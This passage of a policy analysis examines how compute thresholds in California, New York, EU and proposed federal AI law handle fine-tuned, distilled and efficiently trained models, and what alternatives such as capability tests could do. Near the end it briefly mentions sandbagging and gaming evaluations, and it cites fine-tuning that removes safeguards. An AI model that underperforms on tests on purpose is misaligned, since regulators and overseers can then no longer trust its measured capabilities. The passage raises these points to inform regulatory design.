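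A prosecutor could argue for a stricter reading, because the definition of a frontier developer refers to the "technical specifications" for a frontier model, and those specifications include the rule that the original run counts. If that rule also governs how much compute the company "has used", the total is 1.08 × 10^27 and the law covers the company. Cooley doesn't make this argument, but it advises companies that fine-tune, retrain or otherwise materially modify frontier models to check whether New York's nearly identical law applies to them.

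The first reading is better. If the original developer's compute always counted, anyone who fine-tuned a frontier model would become a frontier developer, even a student who spent $100 on it, and the words "the person has used" would add almost nothing. Courts usually avoid interpretations that make part of a law pointless. But no court has decided the question, and the argument for the strict reading is stronger under the FRONTIER Act. Like Illinois's law, the bill omits "the person has used" and refers to an entity that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" above the threshold.

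Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another provider's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission chose a proportion rather than a fixed number because the same amount of new data takes more compute to process in a larger model. A company modifying a large model would therefore exceed a fixed number more easily than a company making a similar change to a small one.

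The next table compares how much compute a company must itself use before it becomes responsible for a modified model. It uses the first reading of California's and New York's definitions.

| Original model's training compute | SB 1047 (vetoed) | EU guidelines | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^24 | No separate rule | 1.7 × 10^24 | 10^26 |
| 3 × 10^25 | No separate rule | 10^25 | 10^26 |
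| 3 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 10^27 | 3 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^26 | 10^26 |

SB 1047's rule would have been the strictest for very large models. The European rule is stricter than California's for smaller models but more lenient when the original model took more than 3 × 10^26 operations to train.

### The one-third rule in practice

For a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, the European limit of one third of the original compute allows up to 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP of further training. That is 33 times the systemic-risk threshold and would cost about $230 million at the 2024 price. A company could therefore spend $200 million modifying such a model without exceeding the limit, but it would have all the systemic-risk duties if it used the same compute to train its own model.

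Under the guidelines, a company below one-third may still have duties, because the test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The fraction is only an "indicative criterion" for this, and the Commission says it must assess each case individually. It could therefore argue that a company became the provider of a new model by using 10^26 FLOP to turn a general chatbot into an expert hacking agent. But the guidelines contain no such example, and a company that stayed below the limit would have good reason to think it had no duties.

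If a company doesn't know how much compute the original model took and can't reasonably estimate it, the guidelines use the relevant legal threshold instead. For a systemic-risk model, this lowers the limit to a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A company that uses 10^25 FLOP to modify a 10^27 model is then the provider of the result if it can't find out the original's compute, but probably not if it can. Companies therefore have a good reason to ask the original developer, which has some influence over their legal status because it can choose whether to tell them.

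Another gap appears when the original model is just below the systemic-risk threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2 × 10^24. The total of 1.1 × 10^25 exceeds the threshold, but the second company's added compute is only 22% of the original, so it doesn't become the provider. The first company isn't responsible for training that someone else did on its own behalf. Nobody has to notify the Commission, although the first company would have had to if it had done the extra training itself. This can happen with any original model trained with between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP.

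The Commission admits that few modifications currently exceed one-third and says the rule is mainly meant for the future. Modifications that large may be arriving sooner than it expected. In July, Hsiao (2026) reported in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers were building products on Chinese open models. An earlier example is Composer 2, a coding model that the American company Cursor released in March 2026. After users noticed signs of the model's origin, Cursor acknowledged that it had built Composer 2 from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, but said that only about a quarter of the final model's compute had come from that base.

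If that is accurate, Cursor used about three times as much compute as Moonshot, which is nine times the European limit. The original Kimi K2 took about 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP, and K2.5 built on it, so Cursor would have used at least 9 × 10^24. The two companies' training would total at least 1.2 × 10^25. The guidelines count the compute behind existing weights toward a provider's total, so Composer 2 would be presumed to be a systemic-risk model if Cursor offered it in Europe. In California, Cursor would have no duties for it unless Cursor's own training had used about ten times the 9 × 10^24 minimum.

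In this case, the one-third rule makes a competitor responsible for a product that it largely made itself. The rule works worst for small changes to very large models, where compute is a poor measure of risk. Qi and colleagues removed most of a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it on only ten examples, and any compute threshold low enough to catch that would also cover every hobbyist who fine-tunes a model.

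### What the original developer's duties cover

One defense of these gaps is that the original model's developer has already assessed it. A covered developer must consider how people might misuse its model, and a modified version usually inherits most of its abilities from the original. If the original can't help anyone build a biological weapon, a little fine-tuning on customer-service conversations won't change that. Requiring every company that fine-tunes the model to repeat the assessment would be expensive and provide little new information.

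The Commission's reasoning partly relies on this. It says a provider can't reasonably foresee how a very large modification will change the systemic risk, which implies that the provider should be able to foresee the effects of smaller ones. The original RAISE Act was more explicit. It required developers to describe how they tested whether someone could modify a frontier model, or use it to create another one, in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. The amended act doesn't mention such tests, so a developer's framework could satisfy the law without them.

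The FRONTIER Act would restore some of this protection. It treats releasing a model's weights, or letting customers fine-tune it in a new way, as a substantial modification if the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. This is the right time for an assessment, because the developer can still decide not to release the weights.

How much the original developer can do afterward depends on who controls the weights. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's service, the weights stay on the developer's computers. The developer can check the training data, screen for dangerous requests with a second model and close the account. The Commission suggests that control over the weights may also help determine which company has modified the model. The developer can include its compliance costs in the price, so the customer still pays part of them.

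None of this is possible once someone has downloaded the weights. The original developer may not learn about an incident involving a modified copy. Hochul's 2025 memorandum allowed a developer to explain the limits of its knowledge when it reported an incident with a model that an unaffiliated company had modified. The amended act omits that provision. It still requires developers to report incidents involving "its frontier models", but does not specify whether those include copies modified by others.

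The reply also depends on the original developer having duties. Moonshot probably has none in the American states, so a company there that builds on a Kimi model can't rely on a legally required assessment. If both companies stay below 10^26 operations, neither has to publish a framework or report an incident, however capable the final model is.

The argument is weaker still for distilled models. A student model has different weights from its teacher and often a different developer, and it may lack every safeguard that the teacher's developer paid for. If the student causes harm, the teacher's developer has no clear duty to report it, because the student is not one of its models. The teacher's developer can look for suspicious accounts and close them, but this is another expense that its rival doesn't have.

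## Efficient training and computing power spent after training

A developer can build a strong model below a compute threshold without copying another developer's model. It can use training methods that need fewer operations, or use more computing power after training to answer each question. Developers have ordinary commercial reasons to do both, since computing power is expensive. But both make the total compute used in training a less reliable measure of what a model can do.

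### How quickly training becomes more efficient

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. It improves when researchers find better model designs and training methods or prepare better data. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3, a model from 2020, but does much better on a broad set of exam questions, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

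Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured how fast this happens. They first turned 1,324 benchmark results from 179 models into a single capability score for each model. They then related that score to training compute:

C = k ln F + b

Here, C is the capability score and F is training compute. The number k shows how much extra compute helps, and b reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models within a generation share the same methods and differ mainly in scale. Its average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. As b rises, a developer can reach the same score with less compute, and the yearly reduction is

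e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore fell by a factor of about six each year. This figure excludes distilled models, whose abilities come partly from the compute used to train a teacher model.

The best recent measurement of the improvement in training efficiency is sixfold, but it is very uncertain. The result is about fourfold with k from the Llama 2 models alone and about twentyfold with k from Llama 3.1. Also including statistical error widens the range to between no improvement and fiftyfold.

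Some other recent estimates are higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the AI safety research institute MIRI, tracks the models that reached each capability level with the least compute so far. Its weighted average is about 60-fold a year and its median is 16-fold. In Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026, Anson Ho, the first author of the sixfold estimate, gave a personal best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. A rate of several times a year seems well supported, but a more exact figure does not.

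The threefold rate often cited in policy debates is older. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, an efficiency gain of slightly less than threefold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still cites a 2024 study's range of two- to sixfold a year.

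The table starts with a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today and shows how much compute it would take later.

| Yearly gain | After one year | After three years | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 1.3 years |
| Tenfold | 10^25 | 10^23 | 1 year |

Even at the old rate of threefold a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls from the American threshold to below the European one in about two years. At tenfold a year, it falls in three years to 10^23 FLOP, the Commission's rough guide to whether a model counts as general-purpose.

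The later figures in the table may be too low, because efficiency gains seem to be smaller in small training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares older and newer designs at different scales. An earlier study estimated a 22,000-fold gain over ten years, but at 10^16 FLOP the gain could be only about 20-fold. Most of the measured improvement came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the Transformer, which current language models use and whose advantage grows with compute. However, the experiments went no higher than 10^18 FLOP, and Ho points out that applying their results to runs of 10^23 FLOP requires a very long extrapolation.

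Better data may explain more of the gain than better algorithms. Ho notes that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold yearly gain would make the newer model's training about a million times more efficient. Their designs don't differ nearly enough to explain a gain that large. Developers now filter their data carefully, generate much of it with other models and pay experts to write problems. Paying experts $100 million for training problems adds nothing to a developer's compute total, though the money would probably count toward the FRONTIER Act's spending test.

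The price of running models is also falling, but the figures for this trend do not describe training. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year, partly because of market forces and cheaper hardware. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses an estimate that excludes hardware gains, in which the compute needed to run a model at a fixed score falls about 3.2-fold a year.

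A model that needs little compute to run may even have taken more compute to train. Suppose two developers each train a model with 10 billion parameters, one on 2 trillion tokens and the other on 20 trillion. Because the models are the same size, they need the same compute to run. But by the 6 × P × D formula, the first took 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train and the second, which is probably much better, took 1.2 × 10^24.

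### Why followers escape and leaders may not

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) describe two effects of falling training costs. The access effect is that more developers can reach a given level of performance, because doing so takes less money over time. The performance effect is that any fixed budget buys better performance than before. The largest spenders also benefit from the performance effect, so they tend to reach new capabilities first, even as older ones spread.

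The access effect comes from both better methods and cheaper chips. At the 2024 price, 10^26 operations cost about $70 million. If methods became three times as efficient each year, the same capability would cost about $2.6 million after three years, at the same price per operation. Epoch AI finds that chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. Three years of that growth would further reduce the cost to about $800,000.

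Leaders can stay ahead even when efficiency improves equally for everyone. Suppose a leader trains with 5 × 10^26 FLOP and a follower with 5 × 10^25, and efficiency improves threefold a year for both. If the follower never increases its compute, it matches the leader's first model after 2.1 years while staying below the American threshold. But if the leader increases its compute fivefold a year, the recent trend at the frontier, it will by then be using almost 300 times as much as the follower, up from ten times.

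Later evidence broadly supports this argument. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes that developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't make up the difference through efficiency. Even excellent researchers need a lot of compute to test new methods. Smaller developers can copy the leaders' published ideas, but the leaders can also copy theirs. Distillation helps smaller developers most, but it probably only narrows a tenfold gap.

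A developer that trails the leader can still come very close to it for a while. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and, more speculatively, that OpenAI's o1 took about 4 × 10^25. R1 was released within months of o1 and scored slightly below it on some benchmarks. If both estimates are right, the European threshold fell between two models that many customers would have considered alternatives.

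A fixed threshold therefore misses developers that later match older capabilities, though the newest capabilities mostly appear in models above it. This is partly reassuring for severe risks, because Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous capabilities to appear first at the developers that spend the most. Overseeing those developers can therefore address the worst risks for a time. They can also warn others and build defenses, such as tools that find software flaws before attackers do.

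The protection is temporary because a capability remains dangerous when it takes less compute to train. If training a model that can find unknown software flaws takes 10^27 FLOP today, a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency would reduce that to 10^26 in about 15 months. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) warns that rules based on compute would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. A chip that performs 10^14 useful operations per second completes about 3 × 10^21 in a year. At the sixfold rate, the compute needed for a capability that takes 10^27 FLOP today would fall to that level in about seven years. This assumes that the gains continue at such small scales, which the experiments with older and newer designs give some reason to doubt.

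The effect of the followers' exemption on competition depends on what customers need. Pilz and colleagues point out that programs for reading handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so further progress hardly matters. If email summaries also reach a point where improvement hardly matters, an exempt follower can soon match a covered leader at that task. In trading or law, where one customer's model may compete directly with another's, even a small lead could be worth a lot. Leaders therefore probably lose more business because of the exemption in routine work.

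Leading developers don't always use more training compute for each new model. GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. The best model on the market can therefore fall below a threshold that its predecessors were approaching, at least for one generation.

### More computing power for each answer

A finished model can often do better with more inference compute, either by reasoning at length before answering or by making many attempts and keeping the best. Suppose a model solves a programming problem in 10% of its attempts, and a test reliably shows which programs work. With 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

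1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%

The extra attempts don't change the model or add anything to its training compute.

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that this could break the whole approach of regulating by training compute. As a rule of thumb, he counts each tenfold increase in inference compute as worth 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times the usual inference compute would then perform like one trained with

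10^(24 + 0.7 × 4) = 10^26.8 ≈ 6 × 10^26 FLOP

The model's performance would be well above what either threshold is meant to catch, although its training compute is below both.

Ord also notes that many techniques reach a plateau, after which more inference compute doesn't help, and that researchers need time to find ways past it. Giving an older model 100,000 times the usual compute might waste most of it. But in early 2025 he thought this limit was rising quickly, because OpenAI had shown o3 making use of 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model.

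The gains also vary by task. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute can usually replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute, after which performance levels off. In mathematics and programming, they estimate that a developer can reduce training compute by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Answers in these fields are easier to check than, for example, a business plan, so a system can recognize a good attempt when it produces one.

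Extra inference is a costly way to compete for ordinary customers. If an answer normally costs a tenth of a cent, one that uses 10,000 times the compute costs $10. Few people would pay that for help with an email, but a criminal might pay it to find a serious flaw in banking software. Extra inference therefore weakens the thresholds as a safety measure more than it helps an exempt developer undercut its rivals. Barnett adds that very heavy inference may still need large computing clusters, which are easier for governments to monitor.

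More recent evidence suggests that reasoning helps small models a great deal, but not equally on everything. Epoch AI reports that early reasoning models reached the same scores on some mathematics and science tests as earlier models with about a tenth of the training compute. Epoch AI has also compared four of the small models that DeepSeek distilled from R1:

| Model size | Competition mathematics (AIME) | Other mathematics problems (MATH) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
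|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter model does almost as well on the MATH problems as a model more than four times its size, but it falls far behind on graduate-level science. This is perhaps because the science questions also require a lot of knowledge, which a small model has less room to store. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of longer reasoning, since distillation also improved all four models. But it suggests that longer reasoning can't make up for a model's smaller size on every task.

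Some harmful uses don't need the best models. *Small models, big threats* (2026) studies models with fewer than 30 billion parameters and finds that the societal harm campaigns it examines would take only modest compute. It concludes that this complicates safety rules designed around high-compute models.

*Beyond Training* found that, as of September 2026, the EU AI Act, the revoked American executive order and a non-binding British code attached no duty to inference compute. The American state laws, which the paper does not list, also set their threshold by training compute alone. The European Commission could still designate a model that performs unusually well with long reasoning.

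Pistillo and Villalobos propose converting unusually high inference compute into training compute. They estimate that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would normally use about 10^11 operations per request. If its developer used 10^14, the law would treat the thousandfold increase as a hundredfold increase in training compute and count the model at 10^26 FLOP. But users can often choose how long a model reasons, so the same model could be covered at one setting and exempt at another.

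Ord suggests a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models whose post-training lets them benefit from large amounts of inference. This threshold would be easier to apply because it depends on the model, not on each use. But Ord admits it would make the rules more complicated and less clear-cut. It would also cover many more developers, since training models to reason is now common. DeepSeek-R1, at an estimated 4 × 10^24 FLOP, would exceed the threshold.

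### Reusing and expanding models

Pistillo and Villalobos also describe ways to build a new model from an older one, including fine-tuning, distillation and kickstarting. In kickstarting, trained models guide a new one that can eventually surpass them. In one experiment, the new model needed about a tenth as many steps to match one trained from scratch. A similar method, reincarnation, reuses earlier work in reinforcement learning. Researchers using it needed 10 to 15 times less compute to match a previous model and two to five times less to surpass it.

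In model expansion, a developer adds new parameters to a trained model and continues training. The larger model learns faster because it keeps what the smaller one learned. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this cuts training compute by 20% to 76%. If expansion halves the compute for a model that would take 1.6 × 10^26 operations to train from scratch, the total falls to 8 × 10^25, below the American threshold.

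A developer could also try to keep each stage below a threshold, for example by training a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and then expanding it with another 7 × 10^25. Europe adds the two stages together, and California probably does too. If a different company carried out the second stage, however, that company might escape California's law, as with fine-tuning.

For reused models, Pistillo and Villalobos propose either covering every model whose teacher was above the threshold or lowering the threshold tenfold, to 10^25 operations in the United States and 10^24 in Europe. For expanded models, they suggest a threshold of 5 × 10^25 in the United States, or 2 × 10^25 to allow for the largest savings, and a tenth of those figures in Europe. Either American threshold would cover the expanded model in the example.

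These fixes would treat models of similar ability more alike, but they rely on weak estimates. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the estimates come from experiments that weren't designed for this purpose. Many of the expansion experiments used small models, such as versions of BERT and GPT-2, so the savings at 10^26 operations could be quite different.

It is also hard to justify a special threshold for expansion but not for other efficient methods. Saving half the compute is equivalent to less than eight months of general progress, even at the old threefold rate. If the law lowers the threshold for a developer that expands a model, it should arguably do the same for one that finds better data. Otherwise developers will have a reason to classify expansion as some other technique.

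Pistillo and Villalobos also imagine a developer that trains a teacher model above the threshold, never releases it and sells only a smaller student. The American state laws would still cover this company, because training the teacher is enough to make it a frontier developer. The student would need no model report, like other distilled models below the threshold.

### Whether developers avoid the thresholds on purpose

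Pistillo and Villalobos say developers could deliberately avoid compute thresholds, but name no developer that has done so. Heim and Koessler distinguish deliberate avoidance from ordinary efficiency gains, which they regard as gradual technical progress, not active circumvention. The distinction depends on a developer's reasons, which a low compute total doesn't reveal.

The technical explanation for why OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 is convincing. Avoiding American law would have been a strange motive in August 2025, because President Trump had already revoked the executive order and SB 53 was not yet law. American export controls, which limit Chinese developers' access to advanced chips, are also a more obvious cause of those developers' low compute totals than an effort to avoid regulation.

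Efficiency gains give developers a new way to avoid a threshold by waiting. If efficiency triples each year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by about a sixth in two months. A developer that planned a run of 1.15 × 10^26 operations could postpone it for two months and train an equally capable model with about 9.6 × 10^25. But if the model would bring in $300 million a year, the delay would cost about $50 million in revenue, five times the $10 million compliance budget in the earlier example. Trimming the run by the same amount would usually make more sense, because it would reduce performance only a little and wouldn't delay the model.

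Outsiders would find this kind of avoidance difficult to detect. Public estimates of training compute are often wrong by a factor of two or more, so they can't distinguish a run of 9.6 × 10^25 from one of 1.15 × 10^26. Internal planning documents that mention the legal limit would be much better evidence. A cluster of compute totals just below a threshold would also be suspicious, like the cluster of French firms with 49 employees. But developers below the European threshold don't have to notify the Commission, so it would have to request their figures to see such a cluster.

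## How thresholds are updated and what could replace them

Training methods and costs change quickly, so a threshold that fits one year's models may not fit the next year's. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold, but only the legislature can change California's. Under the proposed FRONTIER Act, a federal official could raise the thresholds but not lower them.

### Who can change the number

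Article 51(3) of the AI Act lets the Commission raise or lower the 10^25 threshold and add benchmarks by delegated act, which doesn't require a new law. The European Parliament or the Council can block such an act. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, points out that the article mentions more efficient algorithms and hardware as reasons for a change.

The Commission does not appear to have used this power by early December 2026. The Digital Omnibus did not change the threshold, and *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real" and concludes that Brussels mainly gave itself more time. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the AI Office briefed the Act's Advisory Forum in November on recent developments in capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. The Commission would need such evidence to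 justify a new threshold, but no proposal seems to have followed.

California has moved away from letting officials change the rules. Under SB 1047, a new state board would have updated the law's scope by regulation. An earlier version of SB 53 gave a similar power to the attorney general. Legislators removed that power to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), and instead required a yearly report from the state's Department of Technology. The department recommends whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but the definitions change only if the legislature passes a bill.

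Legislators can ignore the report that this review produces, so the review hardly makes the thresholds "flexible and readily updated", as California's expert working group wanted in its March 2025 draft. The Reason Foundation, in *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, doubts that the department will be able to persuade legislators. Lawyers have still described the review generously. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) calls the law "designed to evolve", and BCLP's *From Veto to Victory*, which quotes the working group's draft, concludes that the review keeps the regulation current.

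Even a successful recommendation would take effect slowly. The department stopped accepting public comments on June 1, 2026, and its first report is due by January 1, 2027. If legislators acted on it that year, the change would probably apply from January 2028, 19 months after the comments closed. If the comments identified exactly how much compute a dangerous capability required, a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency would make that number about 17 times too high by the time it took effect.

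In August 2026, California's page tracking the department's reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed none as filed, and none seems to have appeared since.

A separate set of recommendations could change coverage more. On November 18, Governor Newsom proposed that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). The size test would disappear if "all" is meant literally, but the announcement also says the aim is to oversee powerful models, so the standards may still have a threshold. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges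 January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026).

The FRONTIER Act, as published by the U.S. House of Representatives, would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security "increase" the compute threshold and the revenue and spending minimums by regulation. It would not let the official lower them or add a different kind of test. At least every two years, the official would have to decide whether an increase was warranted and publish the reasons. An increase could take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

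### Reasons to raise the threshold and reasons to lower it

Orrick and the Carnegie Endowment give opposite reasons for California's yearly review. Orrick expects growing training runs to take more developers over the compute threshold, which is a reason to raise it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) is concerned about models below the threshold. It notes that DeepSeek's latest models would fall outside the law despite doing badly in federal security tests, and that efficiency gains could put more capable models below 10^26 operations. That is a reason to lower the threshold or add a test that doesn't depend on compute.

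These two problems require moving the threshold in opposite directions. With training runs growing fivefold a year, a threshold of 10^26 operations would have to rise to 2.5 × 10^27 in two years to stay at the same fraction of the largest run. With efficiency improving sixfold a year, it would have to fall to about 2.8 × 10^24 over the same period to cover every model as capable as one that takes 10^26 operations today. The two numbers differ by a factor of 900.

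Whether a threshold should rise or fall over time depends on the law's purpose. It should rise if the law is meant to cover only the few most advanced developers, but fall if the law is meant to cover every model that could help someone kill 50 people, because a dangerous ability is still dangerous after the leading developers have built more capable models.

California's instructions to its department mostly give it reasons to raise the thresholds. The definition of a frontier model should cover models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", according to the statute as reproduced in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. The FRONTIER Act would instead require the official to set each threshold to cover only the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, while taking account of more efficient algorithms. Such algorithms are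 a reason to lower a compute threshold, but the official couldn't lower one.

Five invented companies show the effect of an upward-only power. The publisher is the one from earlier, with a large but weak newspaper model.

| | Leader | Efficient rival | Laboratory | Distiller | Publisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3 × 10^27 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^26 |
| Model's ability | Very high | Nearly as high | Nearly as high | Nearly as high | Low |
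| AI spending last year | $12 billion | $2 billion | $1.2 billion | $300 million | $200 million |
| Threshold of 10^26 | Covered | Covered | Exempt | Exempt | Covered |
| Raised to 10^27 | Covered | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Lowered to 5 × 10^25 | Covered | Covered | Covered | Exempt | Covered |

An official who can only raise the compute threshold could exempt the publisher from duties it doesn't need, but any increase large enough to do so would also exempt the efficient rival, whose model took less compute. The laboratory and the distiller would stay exempt whatever the official did. Raising the threshold therefore stops the law from covering harmless models, but it also exempts more of the capable ones.

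A reasonable argument for the restriction is that an official who could lower the threshold could extend the law to many companies that Congress never meant to regulate, and a start-up could never be sure of staying exempt. But Congress could prevent that by setting a minimum, such as 10^25, and letting the official raise or lower the threshold as long as it stays above that minimum. Because the bill would also override state laws, only Congress could extend these duties to the developer of a dangerous model below the threshold.

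### A threshold that moves with the largest run

The next table applies five alternatives to the same companies. In the designation row, a regulator can add individual models to those trained with more than 10^26 operations.

| Test | Leader | Efficient rival | Laboratory | Distiller | Publisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the largest run | Covered | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
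| Capability test | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Exempt |
| 10^26, plus designation | Covered | Covered | If designated | If designated | Covered |
| 10^25 and $1 billion in yearly AI spending | Covered | Covered | Covered | Exempt | Exempt |
| Light duties from 10^25, full duties if spending also reaches $1 billion | Full duties | Full duties | Full duties | None | Light duties |

A legislature could define the threshold as a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. With the largest run at 3 × 10^27 floating-point operations, the threshold would be 3 × 10^26. Without new legislation, the law would continue to cover only a small group of developers, which would suit a regulator with few qualified staff.

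However, the regulator would depend on the leading developer to report the size of its largest training run. Other developers couldn't tell whether the law covered them, because the threshold would depend on a figure that a competitor keeps secret. Publishing the threshold every January and keeping it for a year would largely solve this second problem. The leader could still overstate its largest run, which would raise the threshold for its own smaller models as well as everyone else's.

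A moving threshold would cover none of the rival developers that the current one misses, and it would exempt others. If the compute used in the largest training run grew fivefold each year, today's largest model would fall below a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run after about 17 months, no matter how dangerous it still was.

### Capability tests

In August 2026, the Center for Data Innovation proposed replacing fixed compute thresholds with a definition based on what models can do, focusing on capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk. Congress would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, to write the definition in consultation with industry and set up a process for updating it. Michelle Lopes Maldonado, who wrote the proposal, argues that compute thresholds have no strong technical basis and can put equally capable models under different rules. Maldonado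 also wants a single federal definition because the definitions in different laws may diverge further.

A good capability test would classify all five companies correctly. It would identify a strong model whether its developer had distilled it, fine-tuned it or trained it efficiently. The government could test a foreign model with published weights without the developer's help. In theory, a capability test is the most promising alternative for competition between close rivals.

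The proposal still faces the conflict over raising and lowering the threshold. Maldonado wants the category to stay limited to relatively few models, but if the definition depends on dangerous capabilities, more models will meet it as those capabilities spread. The federal center would then have to cover them all or keep raising the standard, which would exempt models it had considered dangerous a year earlier.

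A developer may also learn of its security duties too late, after the model's weights have spent weeks on poorly protected computers. Testing the model during training would give some warning, but a late stage of training can add abilities that earlier versions lacked.

Developers could also manipulate their scores by leaving biology out of the training data and adding it after the test, or by training the model to perform worse than it can, which researchers call sandbagging. Even without such manipulation, scores depend on the tester's effort, since a model may look much more capable after 20 attempts than after one. The rules would have to specify how much compute and which tools the tester may use, and require new tests after major changes to the model.

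Someone also has to decide which models to test. If every developer had to prove that its model was weak, small companies would have to pay for evaluations that thresholds now spare them. A compute threshold can solve this problem if it is used only to select which models to test. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), recommends treating a compute threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny" and having a way to update it. Heim and Koessler favor a similar approach.

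This catches efficient rivals only if the filter is low. A filter at 10^24 operations would send both the laboratory and the distiller for testing, but one at 10^26 would miss them. How low the filter can be set depends on what the first tests cost. A short automated screening that cost $50,000 (an invented figure) would add less than 0.1% to the computing cost of a 10^26 run at the 2024 price, about 7% at 10^24, and about 70% at 10^23. A filter near 10^24 therefore looks affordable, as long as only models that do well in the screening need the expensive tests.

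### Designating individual models

American legislators could instead copy the European Commission's power to designate a model below the threshold. The regulator would measure the model, and the developer would learn that it was covered when the decision arrived. Designation could reach any of the rival models that the threshold misses, but only one at a time and usually after release.

A regulator could shorten the delay by deciding in advance what evidence it needs. For example, it could send a notice to the developer of any model that came within a set margin of a covered model on several public benchmarks, and the developer would have 30 days to object. Developers could then roughly predict whether they would receive a notice. They could avoid one by keeping their models off the benchmarks, but they would lose sales because they use the scores to attract customers.

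Some developers will reasonably worry that officials with this much discretion could single out a company's model to punish a critic or help a competitor. Published criteria and a right to appeal would reduce this risk, but appeals would add to the delay that already makes designation weak.

### A lower compute threshold with a spending test

Anthropic's framework already combines a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP with a test of AI revenue or research spending. If that test exempts small companies, the compute threshold only has to exclude rich companies with no serious general-purpose model, such as a bank that trains software to detect fraud.

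The developer would measure its own spending, and an auditor could check the accounts. The developer would usually know months ahead that its spending was approaching $1 billion, earlier than it would learn the result of a capability test. As with the FRONTIER Act, the main way to avoid the threshold would be to label spending as something that doesn't count toward it. A foreign developer's accounts could also be hard for an American regulator to check.

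In the table, this test exempts the publisher and covers the efficient rival and the laboratory, so it does better than 10^26 alone. It does not cover the distiller, which falls below both the compute threshold and the spending minimum. Lowering the compute threshold to 10^24 would not be enough, because the distiller spends only $300 million a year. Legislators could also lower the spending minimum to $300 million, but the test would then start to cover the start-ups they wanted to protect.

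### Lighter duties for smaller developers

The state laws already give smaller developers lighter duties, but only for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A legislature could extend those lighter duties to models above 10^25 operations and reserve the full set for companies that spend heavily. Each developer would still calculate its own compute and would usually know before training which duties apply to it.

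More levels would also reduce the incentive to stay just below a threshold. In the earlier example, a company needed $25 million in additional revenue to pay for $10 million in new duties. If the duties were split into five steps of $2 million each, it would need only $5 million in additional revenue at each step. Some costs, such as hiring an auditor, are harder to divide.

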